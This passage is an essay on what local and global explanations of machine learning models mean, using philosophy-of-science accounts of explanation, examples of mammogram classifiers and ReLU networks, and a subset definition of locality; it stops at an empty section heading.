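# Local and global explanations of machine learning models

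## What an explanation of a model consists of

Local and global explanations are two ways to explain why a machine learning model gives the outputs it does. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs fit a collection of examples. A local explanation covers a small part of what the model does, often a single output, and a global explanation covers all of it. Doctors, loan applicants and engineers have reason to ask for both, because many models now in use have millions or billions of these settings, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model produced a particular output.

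The field that tries to supply such explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), who reviewed more than fifty earlier surveys in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, date the abbreviation to 2004 and report that it became popular after the US defence research agency DARPA took up the subject. The field's vocabulary has never settled. Researchers sometimes use "explainable", "interpretable" and "understandable" as synonyms and sometimes don't, and much of the dispute over whether anyone can explain complex models depends on what these words mean. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) tried to clarify them using the philosophy of science, where explanation has been a subject in its own right since the 1940s.

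### A model as a function

A trained classifier pairs each input with an output, so one can treat it as a mathematical function f from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes between this function, the machinery that computes it, and the procedure that trained the machinery.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer, and radiologists grade it as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to assign these grades using 41,479 mammograms of 27,684 women, each already graded by an experienced radiologist. They then tested it on 8,677 mammograms not used in training. Erasmus and colleagues report that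 it agreed with the experts 77% of the time over the four categories, and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. In routine clinical use, radiologists accepted 94% of its dense or non-dense assessments, but they were reviewing the network's answers, which makes agreement easier to reach than when they grade independently.

The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for sorting images. An image enters as a grid of numbers. Seventeen convolutional layers transform the grid one after another: each multiplies small patches of numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. An eighteenth layer turns the result into four scores, and the classifier outputs the category with the highest score. If w stands for all the weights together, and z_c(x; w) for the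 score of category c on image x, then

f(x) = the category c for which z_c(x; w) is largest.

The *resnet18* documentation page for PyTorch, a software library, lists 11,689,512 adjustable numbers for the standard version of the model, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. A version with four categories has a smaller last layer and about 11.2 million adjustable numbers in total.

### Explanandum and explanans

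Suppose the network has graded a mammogram as dense, and someone asks why. Erasmus and colleagues adopt an account from philosophy in which an answer has three parts. The explanandum (plural explananda) is the thing to explain, here the grade. The explanans is what explains it. The third part is a process, such as a deduction, that connects the two.

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) uses "explanandum" to mean the sentence that describes a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) uses the word for either. For models, it is more convenient to treat the explanandum as a sentence, such as "The network grades mammogram I as dense", because sentences can be collected into sets and the sets compared.

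Hempel and Oppenheim also described the connecting step, in what philosophers now call the deductive-nomological or DN form (from *nomos*, Greek for law). The explanans contains general laws L and statements of particular fact C, and the explanandum E follows from them by logic alone:

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
therefore E (the explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. E, the statement to be explained, must follow deductively from the explanans, the statements that explain it. The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them. The explanans must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it. Finally, the explanans must be true. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its column drops briefly before it rises. The laws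 concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The particular facts are that the tube is glass, that it holds mercury and that it is in hot water. Together, the laws and facts entail both the drop and the rise that follows.

A classifier fits the same pattern. Take a toy one that looks at a single pixel of brightness p, gives "dense" the score 3p − 1 and "non-dense" the score 1 − p, and outputs whichever is higher. If p = 0.8, the scores are 1.4 and 0.2, and the output has to be "dense". The scoring rules and the rule for choosing between scores do the work of laws, and the brightness is the particular fact. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues put the architecture and every one of the weights where the toy has its two formulas, and the full set of pixel values where it has p. (They also list the output among the facts, which one had better leave out: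 with the classification already among the premises, E follows without any law, and the second condition forbids that.)

They also sketch explanations of the same network on three other accounts. An inductive-statistical explanation uses statistical laws that make the phenomenon being explained probable. A causal-mechanical explanation traces causal processes and their interactions, and a new mechanist explanation shows how parts and their activities produce the phenomenon.

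### Explaining without understanding

Nobody can follow the DN explanation of a mammogram's grade. Reading out the model's weights at one per second would take more than four months, and the computation for one image of standard size takes 1.81 billion operations, according to PyTorch. Yet the weights, architecture and pixel values together entail the grade just as surely as the two formulas entail the toy model's output.

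Erasmus and colleagues conclude that a printout of the weights is still an explanation, but that it does not provide understanding. They find broad agreement in recent philosophy of understanding that to understand a phenomenon, one must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about what that condition is. In Henk de Regt's version, a scientist must be able to recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without doing exact calculations, which someone with only a printout of the weights cannot do. Because understanding requires this further condition, a person can have an explanation and still not understand.

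So they arrive at what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. In a DN explanation, if E follows from a law L and some facts, it also follows from those facts and a longer list of laws that jointly entail L, so the longer version is still a DN explanation. For example, one can explain why a steel bearing rolls towards a magnet by citing the attraction of ferrous metals to magnetic fields, or by citing the laws of magnetic force, friction and motion along with the starting distance. The second explanation is harder to understand, but the deduction holds. A similar argument applies to the other accounts, since a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. However, the thesis covers only added complexity. Claiming that salt dissolves only when it is under a spell does not explain why it dissolves, because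 the claim replaces a true premise with a false one.

The thesis challenges a trade-off that many people in machine learning take for granted, that more accurate models are less explainable because they are more complex. If the thesis is right, complexity threatens understanding rather than explainability, and understanding varies from person to person. An engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist or a patient cannot. Philosophers who hold that an explanation must suit its audience will reject this distinction between explanation and understanding, because for them an unreadable list explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply mainly that having separate words for the two is useful, because it lets us say what is wrong with the list. That seems fair, though it is more a reason to adopt the vocabulary than a proof that the other side is mistaken. Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying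 Explanations* accepts the thesis on all four accounts of explanation and denies it only on a fifth, which ties explanation to unifying many phenomena under few principles.

### Whether a list of weights contains laws

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the DN explanation fails on its own terms, which would be a more damaging objection. In his view, the claim that opaque machine learning models are scientifically explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that somebody can always give a true account of what produced it.

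Páez's most direct argument relies on Hempel's requirement that a law be general in form. A finite conjunction of statements about particular cases is not a law, however long it is. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a conjunction, because it only lists the value of each weight. The network is custom-made for one task, its settings reflect one body of data, and the features it uses need not correspond to any natural kind.

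He is right about the weights alone, but the deduction uses more than the weights. In the toy classifier, the numbers 3 and −1 are particular facts, but the rule "for every brightness p, the score for dense is 3p − 1" covers any number of inputs, including ones that nobody has tried. The rule is still about a single artefact. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that kind of limit, at least in the informal part of their paper, where they count Galileo's rule for bodies falling near the Earth's surface as a law although it concerns one planet.

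Another way to meet the objection is to let the general premise be that any network of this design, with any weights w, gives image x the scores z_c(x; w). The 11.2 million weight values then join the pixel values among the particular facts, where a long conjunction does no harm. Such a premise has a reach that a premise about one trained network lacks, since, as Erasmus and Brunet (2022) pointed out in *Interpretability and Unification* in answer to Prasetya, the ResNet-18 architecture serves a variety of image tasks and can sort images into the more than 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Whether the premise is a law or a piece of mathematics remains open. Erasmus and colleagues ask only for something "law-like", and nobody has a definition that would settle the matter. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, counted the characterisation of law-sentences among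 the most vexing problems for the DN account.

Páez also argues that we cannot know whether the explanans is true, because many different settings of the weights yield equally accurate models and there is no way to verify which setting produced a given output. This holds for an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs, but it looks weak for the people who run the model, since they can read the weights from a file. PyTorch's file for the ResNet-18 is 44.7 megabytes. He adds that the non-linear layers make it very hard to relate the weights to features of the image, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. That is true and important, but on the distinction above it is a difficulty about understanding. Páez would accept that description, since he proposes dropping the word "explanation" and judging methods by whether people come to understand a system well enough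 to use it successfully. Both sides therefore want something that a person can follow more easily than the list.

### Interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues say that people reach this understanding through interpretation, which they define as producing from one explanation another that is easier to understand. The doctor who cannot use 11.2 million weights might instead get the mammogram with the pixels that most affected the grade marked on it. Whether this helps the doctor understand the grade depends on the doctor as well as on the image.

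They classify interpretations along three lines, and a single interpretation has a place on each.

- **Total or partial.** A total interpretation changes the explanandum, the explanans and the connecting step. A partial one leaves some of these alone, as when one finds a shorter deduction from the same premises to the same conclusion.
- **Global or local.** A local interpretation explains only some of what the original explanation explained; a global one keeps the full range.
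- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces f with a more understandable function g whose outputs are close to those of f. An isomorphic one restates the model in an equivalent but more familiar form.

The marked-up mammogram is a local explanation, since it concerns one image, and it is usually approximative too. Isomorphic interpretation can work because a person may understand one form of a model but not an equivalent one, just as a reader may understand an English sentence but not its exact translation. It can fail for the same reason, since an equivalent decision tree with a vast number of branches may help nobody.

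Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose a rival to this definition in *Position*. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability provide no formal principles for deriving rules for building models, and they define interpretability through symmetries instead. Erasmus and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism. Their scheme can be applied only after deciding which features make an explanation understandable, and they leave that decision to others.

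### "Local" and "global" in common use

Most of the machine learning literature uses "local" and "global" more simply than this. Schwalbe and Finzel define local explanations as those that explain individual decisions or predictions, and global explanations as those that explain the model and its logic as a whole. Páez makes the same distinction. It works well enough for a first sorting of methods.

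The distinction between local and global explanations leaves out intermediate cases, however. An account of how the network grades the mammograms of women over seventy covers far more than one prediction but far less than the whole model. "The whole model" is ambiguous too. The network will return a grade for any grid of numbers of the right size, including a photograph of a cat, but a radiologist who asks for a global explanation presumably wants to know only how it grades mammograms. The phrase could also refer either to the function f, meaning all the pairings of inputs with outputs, or to the layers and weights that compute it; Räz carefully distinguishes the two. Schwalbe and Finzel themselves write elsewhere of methods that explain "some global properties" of a model, and explaining some properties need not explain the whole.

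The common usage also makes it easy to confuse what is explained (the explanandum) with what explains it (the explanans). Philosophers have mostly classified explanations by their explanans and the step connecting it to the explanandum, as Erasmus and colleagues point out, whereas "local" and "global" compare explananda. The DN explanation of a single mammogram's grade is local by the common definition because it concerns one prediction, but its explanans contains all 11.2 million weights.

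## How one explanation is local relative to another

To keep the explanandum apart from the explanans, Erasmus and colleagues define "local" as a relation between two explanations and make it depend on their explananda alone. Let E be an explanation and D the set of statements that it explains. Let E′ be another explanation, with its own set D′. Then

E′ is local relative to E if and only if D′ ⊆ D,

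which means that E explains everything E′ explains, and perhaps more. The premises don't matter: E′ may share them with E, simplify them or use quite different ones. It also follows that no explanation is local on its own, just as nobody is taller on their own.

### The forces between the planets

Erasmus and colleagues take their main example from physics. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Combined with the masses of the planets and the distances between them, the law gives the force between any two planets. The eight planets form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so D contains 28 statements.

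Someone who cares only about Earth can use a narrower law. Earth's mass M is the same in every calculation, so it can be combined with G into a constant k = GM, about 3.99 × 10¹⁴ metres cubed per second squared. The law becomes F = km/r². Jupiter has a mass of 1.90 × 10²⁷ kilograms and comes within about 6.3 × 10¹¹ metres of Earth. At that distance, the Earth law and Newton's law give the same force, 1.9 × 10¹⁸ newtons. The Earth law does not give the force between Mars and Jupiter. D′ therefore contains only the 7 statements that involve Earth. All of them are in D, so the explanation by the Earth law is local relative to the explanation by Newton's law. The reverse is not true, because D contains 21 statements that D′ lacks.

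In this example, the inclusion holds because Newton's law and Earth's mass together imply the Earth law, so whatever follows from the Earth law also follows from Newton's law and the same observations. Such an implication between premises is sufficient for inclusion but not necessary. A causal account of how the mammogram network graded one image is local relative to a DN explanation of all its grades, whether or not the premises of either imply the premises of the other. E′ also does not have to be simpler. An explanation that used Newton's law in full to explain only the seven forces on Earth would be just as local.

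### An order without a measure

Locality is transitive because it is defined by set inclusion, which is transitive. An explanation of the force between Earth and Mars is local relative to an explanation of Earth's seven forces, which is local relative to an explanation of all 28 forces, so the Earth–Mars explanation is also local relative to the explanation of all 28. Likewise, an explanation of the mammogram grade of one woman over seventy can be local relative to an explanation of the grades of all women over seventy, which can in turn be local relative to an explanation of every grade.

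The subset definition covers the intermediate cases that the usual division into local and global omits. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) recognise a middle scope for explanations of groups of examples, such as the false positives of a certain class. Under the subset definition, this third category is unnecessary because there can be any number of levels between local and global.

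Every explanation is also local relative to itself, because Erasmus and colleagues write "subset" rather than "proper subset", and every set is a subset of itself. Two explanations of the same things are local relative to each other, however much they differ otherwise, as with the DN explanation and the new mechanist explanation of a single grade.

As a result, an interpretation that keeps the full range of explananda meets their definition of local, even though their classification counts it as global, not local. Requiring D′ to be a proper subset of D would remove this overlap and still fit their examples, in which D′ is always smaller than D. An explanation that meets this requirement can be called strictly local relative to E.

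In many pairs of explanations, neither is local relative to the other. For example, an explanation of the seven forces on Mars shares only one explanandum with an explanation of the seven forces on Earth, the force between the two planets. An explanation of the single force between Jupiter and Saturn covers fewer forces than the Earth explanation, but it isn't local relative to it because they share no explanandum. Similarly, an explanation of one forty-year-old's mammogram grade is not local relative to an explanation of thousands of grades for women over seventy.

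The relation puts some explanations in order but does not measure how much any of them covers. Counting statements would work for the planets but not for infinite sets, since there are as many real numbers between 0 and 1 as between 0 and 2. Probability could also measure coverage, for example as the share of mammograms reaching a clinic that an explanation covers. If D′ is a subset of D, the share for E′ is never larger than the share for E. But a larger share does not imply inclusion, and the shares will differ between clinics with younger and older patients, whereas inclusion stays the same.

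### Why the explananda have to mention inputs

Just as each explanandum in the gravity example names two planets as well as a force, each explanandum for a machine learning model has to name an input as well as an output. An example from Erasmus and colleagues shows why, although they use it for another purpose. A network has learned the absolute value function h(x) = |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers. E explains the network's outputs for the inputs −1 and 1. E′ covers only positive inputs, for which the simpler rule f(x) = x is enough, so it explains the output for 1 but not for −1.

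E′ is plainly the narrower explanation. However, both outputs are the number 1. If the explananda were bare output values, D and D′ would both be the set {1}, and E would be local relative to E′ as well. With statements, the difference reappears:

D = {"h gives 1 for −1", "h gives 1 for 1"}
D′ = {"h gives 1 for 1"}

Treating outputs alone as the explananda would work even worse for a classifier. The mammogram network has only four possible outputs, which form just 15 non-empty sets. Explanations of two women's dense grades would have the same explananda, and explaining four mammograms, one from each category, would cover everything there was to explain.

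The statement must also name the model. Suppose a hospital retrains its network, and the old and new versions both grade mammogram I as dense. These are separate facts about networks with different weights, so a deduction of one is not a deduction of the other. Likewise, a surrogate is a simpler model g fitted to imitate f, and deducing what g outputs for I does not by itself explain what f outputs.

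### Global within a domain

If "local" is defined relatively, "global" must also be relative to something. The natural choice is a domain S, a set of inputs fixed in advance. An explanation is global relative to S if it explains, for every input x in S, why the model gives the output f(x). No explanation limited to S and to this model can cover more.

Researchers choose S in different ways. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for interpreting language-processing models, says a global explanation describes the mechanism for the entire data distribution, which weights inputs by how often they occur. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) refers to the model's behaviour across the entire input space.

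Such domains can differ enormously in size. A standard input image for a ResNet-18 has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. If each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Almost all of these images look like noise. An explanation of the grades for the several thousand mammograms in Lehman and colleagues' test set would be global relative to that set, but strictly local relative to an explanation that covered every possible image.

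An explanation can cover more than the full input space of one network. A general premise about every network of a given design, whatever its weights, explains the outputs of two such networks when combined with the weights of each. A complete account of the mammogram network alone is local relative to this wider explanation. Erasmus and Brunet grant that a description of a particular network will sometimes explain only that network's outputs, while methods such as gradient descent, a standard way of adjusting weights during training, figure in the analysis of many different systems. Whether a wider explanation is also a better one is a separate question.

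*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* argues that many local explanations can be generalised into global ones. Under the subset definition, one easy way to do this is to collect an explanation for each test mammogram and treat the collection as a single explanation. This explanation is global relative to the test set, but it may be unreadable, and it covers no mammogram outside that set. Extending it to new mammograms requires a further inference, which is not justified just by collecting the explanations.

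### Definitions by distance and by range of validity

Many researchers define locality by distance from an input. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) give an unusually precise definition of this kind in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. Their networks predict which of two recipes a person will prefer, or that the preference is uncertain. The data come from 54 people and 100 recipes from an Italian cookery website. The researchers approximate each network with logical rules about recipe features, such as ingredients.

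They start with a region A, which can be any non-empty set of inputs. L(T, f, A) measures how badly a candidate model T imitates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is. T is an explanation of f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε, and
Ω(T) ≤ κ.

Here "inf" stands for the lowest error that the candidate models T′ can reach or approach, ε is a tolerance, and κ is a limit on complexity. The explanation is global if A is X_rel, the part of the input space relevant to the task, for example the inputs on which people intend to use the model. It is local at an input x* if A is the ball of all inputs within distance r of x*.

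This agrees with the subset definition when the ball lies inside X_rel and both explanations reproduce f exactly on their regions, because the statements about inputs in the ball are then a subset of the statements about inputs in X_rel. The agreement can fail in three ways.

None of the definitions prevents the ball from extending outside X_rel. With recipes, for example, the numbers that describe a real dish, changed slightly, may describe one that nobody would cook. An explanation on such a ball covers inputs that the global explanation leaves out, so it is not local relative to the global explanation.

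Another is that many regions are not balls. The positive numbers go on for ever, whereas a ball on the number line stops at a distance r from its centre. The explanation of the absolute value network for positive inputs is therefore not local by the distance definition, whatever the radius. (That assumes ordinary distance. One can turn any set into a ball by decreeing that two different points are at distance 1 if both belong to the set and at distance 2 otherwise. This satisfies the axioms for a distance, but it no longer has anything to do with similarity.)

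The third concerns accuracy and is probably the most serious. The error condition compares T only with the other candidates, so T can satisfy it while imitating the target poorly, as long as no other candidate does better. Suppose the candidates are constant functions, the target is h(x) = |x| on the inputs from −1 to 1, and L is the average squared error. The best constant is 1/2. It counts as an explanation of h on the whole interval but gives the right output for only two inputs, −1/2 and 1/2. A model fitted on a region may therefore explain very few of the target's outputs there.

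*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) also defines local error on a neighbourhood of a point, and gives a lemma that the average local error is no greater than the global error. This is unsurprising, because a model that imitates f over the whole input space also imitates it in each neighbourhood. Choosing a separate model for each neighbourhood should therefore reduce the average error or leave it unchanged.

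Schwalbe and Finzel come closer to the subset definition by classifying explanations according to where they are valid. A local explanation is valid in a neighbourhood of one input or a group of inputs, while a global explanation is valid in the complete space of valid inputs. Allowing groups includes the women over seventy, and limiting the space to valid inputs presumably excludes the photograph of a cat. The two definitions agree as long as an explanation is valid for the same inputs it explains. Schwalbe and Finzel add that local explanations address why the model made a decision and global ones how it makes decisions, which suggests a difference in kind as well as in range.

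### When "global" means guaranteed

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic use "local" and "global" in a way that conflicts with the subset definition. For example, a lender's model might use three yes-or-no features and approve applicants who have a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. It would approve an applicant with a high income, no debts and no guarantor. High income and no debts are together enough for approval, whether or not the applicant has a guarantor, but neither is enough alone.

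*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) calls this kind of explanation global because it holds over the entire input space, so no possible applicant with these two features gets a different decision. The paper contrasts it with explanations from heuristic methods such as LIME, which hold only near a given input. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) reports the same usage. It also notes that counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision would change if the case differed in some respect, are often called "local" because they depend on the particular case.

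Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant. The combination of high income and no debts covers two of them, while the lender's full rule covers all eight. By the subset definition, the explanation that the logicians call global is therefore strictly local relative to the full rule. They call it global because its explanans includes a general premise, that every applicant with high income and no debts gets approval. The two descriptions are compatible because the logicians' use of the word doesn't depend on how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

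*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* fits this distinction less easily. It defines a global explanation as a set of features, such as income alone. The set divides all inputs into regions, and its score depends on how consistently the model behaves within each region. A high score for income would indicate that applicants with equal incomes mostly get the same decision, but not which decision they get. The explanation therefore doesn't imply any statement about a particular input and output, and if it explains anything, it explains a general fact about the model.

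### Whether a function is a different kind of explanandum

Páez bases an objection on this difference. In his view, local methods explain a specific prediction, while global methods explain the entire model, or more exactly the function it performs. The four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues use cover only explanations of individual facts or events. A function with infinitely many input-output pairs is abstract, and Páez considers it more like a law of nature. He concludes that the four accounts exclude global explanations, and that the theory built on them is incomplete at best.

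The objection could also undermine the subset definition. If D contains a function and D′ contains a prediction, neither set is a subset of the other, so a local explanation of a model would not be local relative to a global one.

A good reply is that mathematicians commonly define a function as a set of ordered pairs, so the absolute value function is the set of all pairs (x, |x|). One can then explain a model's function by explaining, for each x, why the model gives the output it does. Each of these explananda is a particular fact, which the DN form explains using the same general premises and a different input. This makes a single prediction a member of D, as the subset definition requires.

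Páez credits Stefan Buijsman with a related suggestion, that a global surrogate might serve as a template that explains a prediction once someone fills in the input. He answers that surrogates are always false. As Cynthia Rudin argues, a perfectly faithful surrogate would equal the original model, so the original would be unnecessary. But this objection does not apply to a DN explanation that uses the model's own architecture and weights, which involves no surrogate.

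The reply leaves out patterns, among other things. The absolute value function is symmetric: h(x) = h(−x) for every x. One deduction shows that the network gives 3 for 3, and another shows that it gives 3 for −3, but neither shows that the function is symmetric. A radiologist might also want to know why the grading network tends to give denser grades to images from one make of scanner. This tendency is a pattern across many grades, and someone explaining each grade separately could easily miss it.

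The reply also leaves out how the model computes the function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the description of the machinery but leaves every input-output pair the same. Someone who asks how the network arrives at its grades is asking about the machinery, which Räz rightly separates from the function.

The definition can cover patterns with a small change, which Erasmus and colleagues do not propose. D and D′ may contain general statements, and E′ is local relative to E if the statements in D together imply every statement in D′. "h gives |x| for every x" implies "h gives 1 for 1", so the explanation of the prediction is local relative to the explanation of the function even if D contains only the general statement. The relation remains reflexive and transitive. It also gives the right result, as strict inclusion does not, when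 E explains the four scores behind a grade and E′ explains only the grade.

This requires an account of what it takes to explain a general statement, and Páez reasonably doubts that there is an agreed one. But two of his own arguments seem to conflict. He likens the model to a law when he argues that global explanations fall outside the theory, then denies that a trained model has the generality of a law when he argues that the DN form fails for predictions. He does say that the model resembles a law only in that both are mathematical functions. But if so, it is hard to see why explaining the pairs one at a time should not be enough.

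### Kepler's laws and Boyle's law

The difficulty with explaining laws goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim. They thought that people do explain laws, for example by deducing Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, together with the mass and radius of the Earth. But they restricted their formal definition of explanation to particular events, and gave the reason in a footnote.

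Let K be Kepler's laws, which describe the orbits of the planets, and let B be Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The conjunction "K and B" is a stronger law than K, and K follows from it. But nobody would accept that deducing K from it explains K, because the conjunction is just K with an irrelevant law about gases attached. Deducing K from Newton's laws does explain K. Both deductions derive K from something stronger, and Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion to tell them apart.

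The same case arises with models. Let M be the rule by which the mammogram network assigns grades, and let R be the rule of an unrelated spam filter. An explanation with the premise "M and R" covers every grade and every decision about an email. An explanation with the premise M covers only the grades, so it is local relative to the wider one. M follows from "M and R", but the wider explanation gives no reason why M holds. The subset definition treats this case like the gravity example, where the wider explanation does give a reason for the narrower one's premise, because Newton's law and the mass of the Earth show where the constant in the Earth law comes from.

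Deduction alone is even more permissive, as another of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples shows. Suppose someone wants to "explain" why Mount Everest is snowcapped using the law that all metals conduct heat well. The law implies the sentence T, "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well". The explanation then adds, as a particular fact, "if T, then Everest is snowcapped", which is true because Everest is snowcapped. This added sentence does not imply that Everest is snowcapped on its own, but it does together with the law. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that they needed a further condition to exclude such arguments. Without one, anybody could add any true particular statement to D, and comparisons between D and D′ would be worthless.

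Some later philosophers looked to unification, as Prasetya does. *Unification and Explanation* (Schurz 2014) compares the version Schurz and Lambert developed in 1994 with earlier ones by Friedman and Kitcher. Unification gives a plausible diagnosis of the Kepler case, because anyone who accepts "K and B" still accepts two separate laws, whereas Newton's laws yield both Kepler's and Galileo's. But Erasmus and Brunet point out that unification is a property of a whole set of argument patterns, not of an individual explanation, so one cannot find it by comparing D with D′.

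For interpretation, Erasmus and colleagues require more than inclusion, since one must also show that the new explanans is some restriction of the old one. Going from "M and R" to M passes that test too, as it should, because a radiologist with no interest in spam then has less to read and loses nothing. The conjunction is a problem only for someone who expects the wider explanation to show why the narrower one is true.

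## How restricting the explanans can make an explanation simpler

An explanation that applies Newton's law in full to Earth's seven forces covers less than an explanation of all 28 forces, but it is no easier to follow. It becomes simpler in a second step, when we replace the explanans with a weaker one that still entails everything left to explain. Erasmus and colleagues call this adducing a restriction on the explanans and illustrate it with the network that computes absolute values.

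### Keeping the condition in the premise

In mathematics, the restriction of a function h to a set A gives the same outputs as h for the inputs in A and is undefined for all others. The absolute value function, written out, has two clauses:

h(x) = x if x ≥ 0
h(x) = −x if x < 0

For positive inputs the second clause never applies, so the explanans shrinks to f(x) = x. This is enough to deduce that the network outputs 3 when the input is 3.

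It is not true of the network in general, however. Erasmus and colleagues state the premise of their narrower explanation simply as f(x) = x, and they leave −1 in the list of observed inputs. Together, these entail that the network outputs −1 for −1, when in fact it outputs 1. Deleting −1 from the list would hide the mistake without correcting it, because the premise would still be false, and Hempel and Oppenheim require a true explanans. The remedy is to write the domain condition into the premise:

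for every x > 0, the network outputs x.

This implies nothing about −1. Erasmus and colleagues clearly intend the condition, since they also write that h and f agree when restricted to x > 0.

The Earth law needs a condition too, that one of the two bodies is Earth. Suppose someone forgot this condition and applied F = km/r² to Mars and Jupiter, with Jupiter's mass as m. The result would be about nine times too large, because k contains Earth's mass, which is about nine times that of Mars.

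### Implication in one direction

If the network outputs |x| for every x, then it outputs x for every x > 0. The converse is false, because a network could output x for every x > 0 and either output 0 for all negative inputs or return them unchanged. Similarly, the Earth law would still hold if Mars and Jupiter did not attract each other. So someone who knows only the narrower explanans cannot deduce the wider one. Dropping the condition x > 0 gives "for every x, the network outputs x", which contradicts the full rule rather than weakening it.

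Besides checking that the new explananda are among the old ones, Erasmus and colleagues require the new explanans to be "somehow restricted" from the old one, but they don't define the phrase. A natural strict reading is that the old explanans entails the new one, with the help of mathematics where necessary. (A surrogate fitted to imitate the model near one input will usually fail this test, because a true description of the model does not entail a slightly inaccurate one.)

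An explanation can easily pass the check on explananda even if its premise is false. For example, someone might claim that the network squares positive inputs and deduce that it outputs 1 for an input of 1. This conclusion is correct and belongs to the original set D, but anyone who relied on the premise would wrongly expect an output of 4 for an input of 2.

In that example the premise is false, so the requirement of truth would already exclude it. But an explanans can be true and still not be a restriction of the original. Suppose the mammogram network always gives the same grade as a certain radiologist, and the radiologist graded mammogram I as dense. It follows that the network graded it as dense. The original explanans entails nothing about the radiologist, so the new one is not a restriction of it. The argument might help predict grades, but it does not make the original explanation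 easier to understand, which was the purpose of interpreting it.

The check on the explanans becomes too weak when the region contains a single input. If x = 1, the full rule entails that the network outputs x², but it also entails that the network outputs 1, which only repeats the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues call the case of a single classification "somewhat trivializing" and say that an explanation can then reduce to a selection of the features that most affect the output. Another way to avoid an empty explanation is to keep the region larger than the question requires. For example, the rule for all x > 0 explains the output for 1 and also gives the outputs for 2 and 3.

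### The linear pieces of a network

So far the example has treated the network as a formula. To see what happens inside, one can build it from two rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s). Then

h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For an input of 3 the units output 3 and 0, and for −3 they output 0 and 3. Whenever x is positive, the second unit is inactive and the first outputs x, so f(x) = x. We need the second unit's weight, −1, to deduce that it is inactive, but a reader of the rule restricted to positive x doesn't need that weight.

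Larger ReLU networks break up in the same way. In *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) define a linear region as a connected open set of inputs on which the network's function is linear, and which cannot be enlarged without losing this property. "Linear" here allows an added constant, as in 2x + 5.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the formula for each piece. They start from the activation pattern, a list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, so multiplication by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros can replace it. For a network with two hidden layers, weights W₀, W₁, w₂ and added constants b₀, b₁, b₂, the score is

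η(x) = w₂D₂(W₁D₁(W₀x + b₀) + b₁) + b₂.

Multiplying out gives η(x) = w̃x + b̃, where w̃ = w₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ and b̃ is the sum of the terms without x. The formula is exact for every input with this pattern.

The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, whose direction depends on whether the unit is on or off, so the region is a convex shape with flat sides. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, because there are only that many patterns. Many patterns never occur. For example, a small network that Sudjianto and colleagues use as an illustration, with two inputs and six hidden units, produces 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns.

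Sudjianto and colleagues also tested regions' formulas outside their regions. One network classified points by which of two concentric rings they lay on. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.92 on its training data. The formula from one region, which held 60 training points, also reached 0.92 on those points, but only 0.50 on all the training data. For a network that predicts house prices, the formula from the region with the most training examples had an average squared error about fifteen times greater on all the training data than within the region. Some formulas from a network for credit decisions worked well outside their regions, so the error from ignoring a domain condition varies, but it may be large.

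### The length of the domain condition

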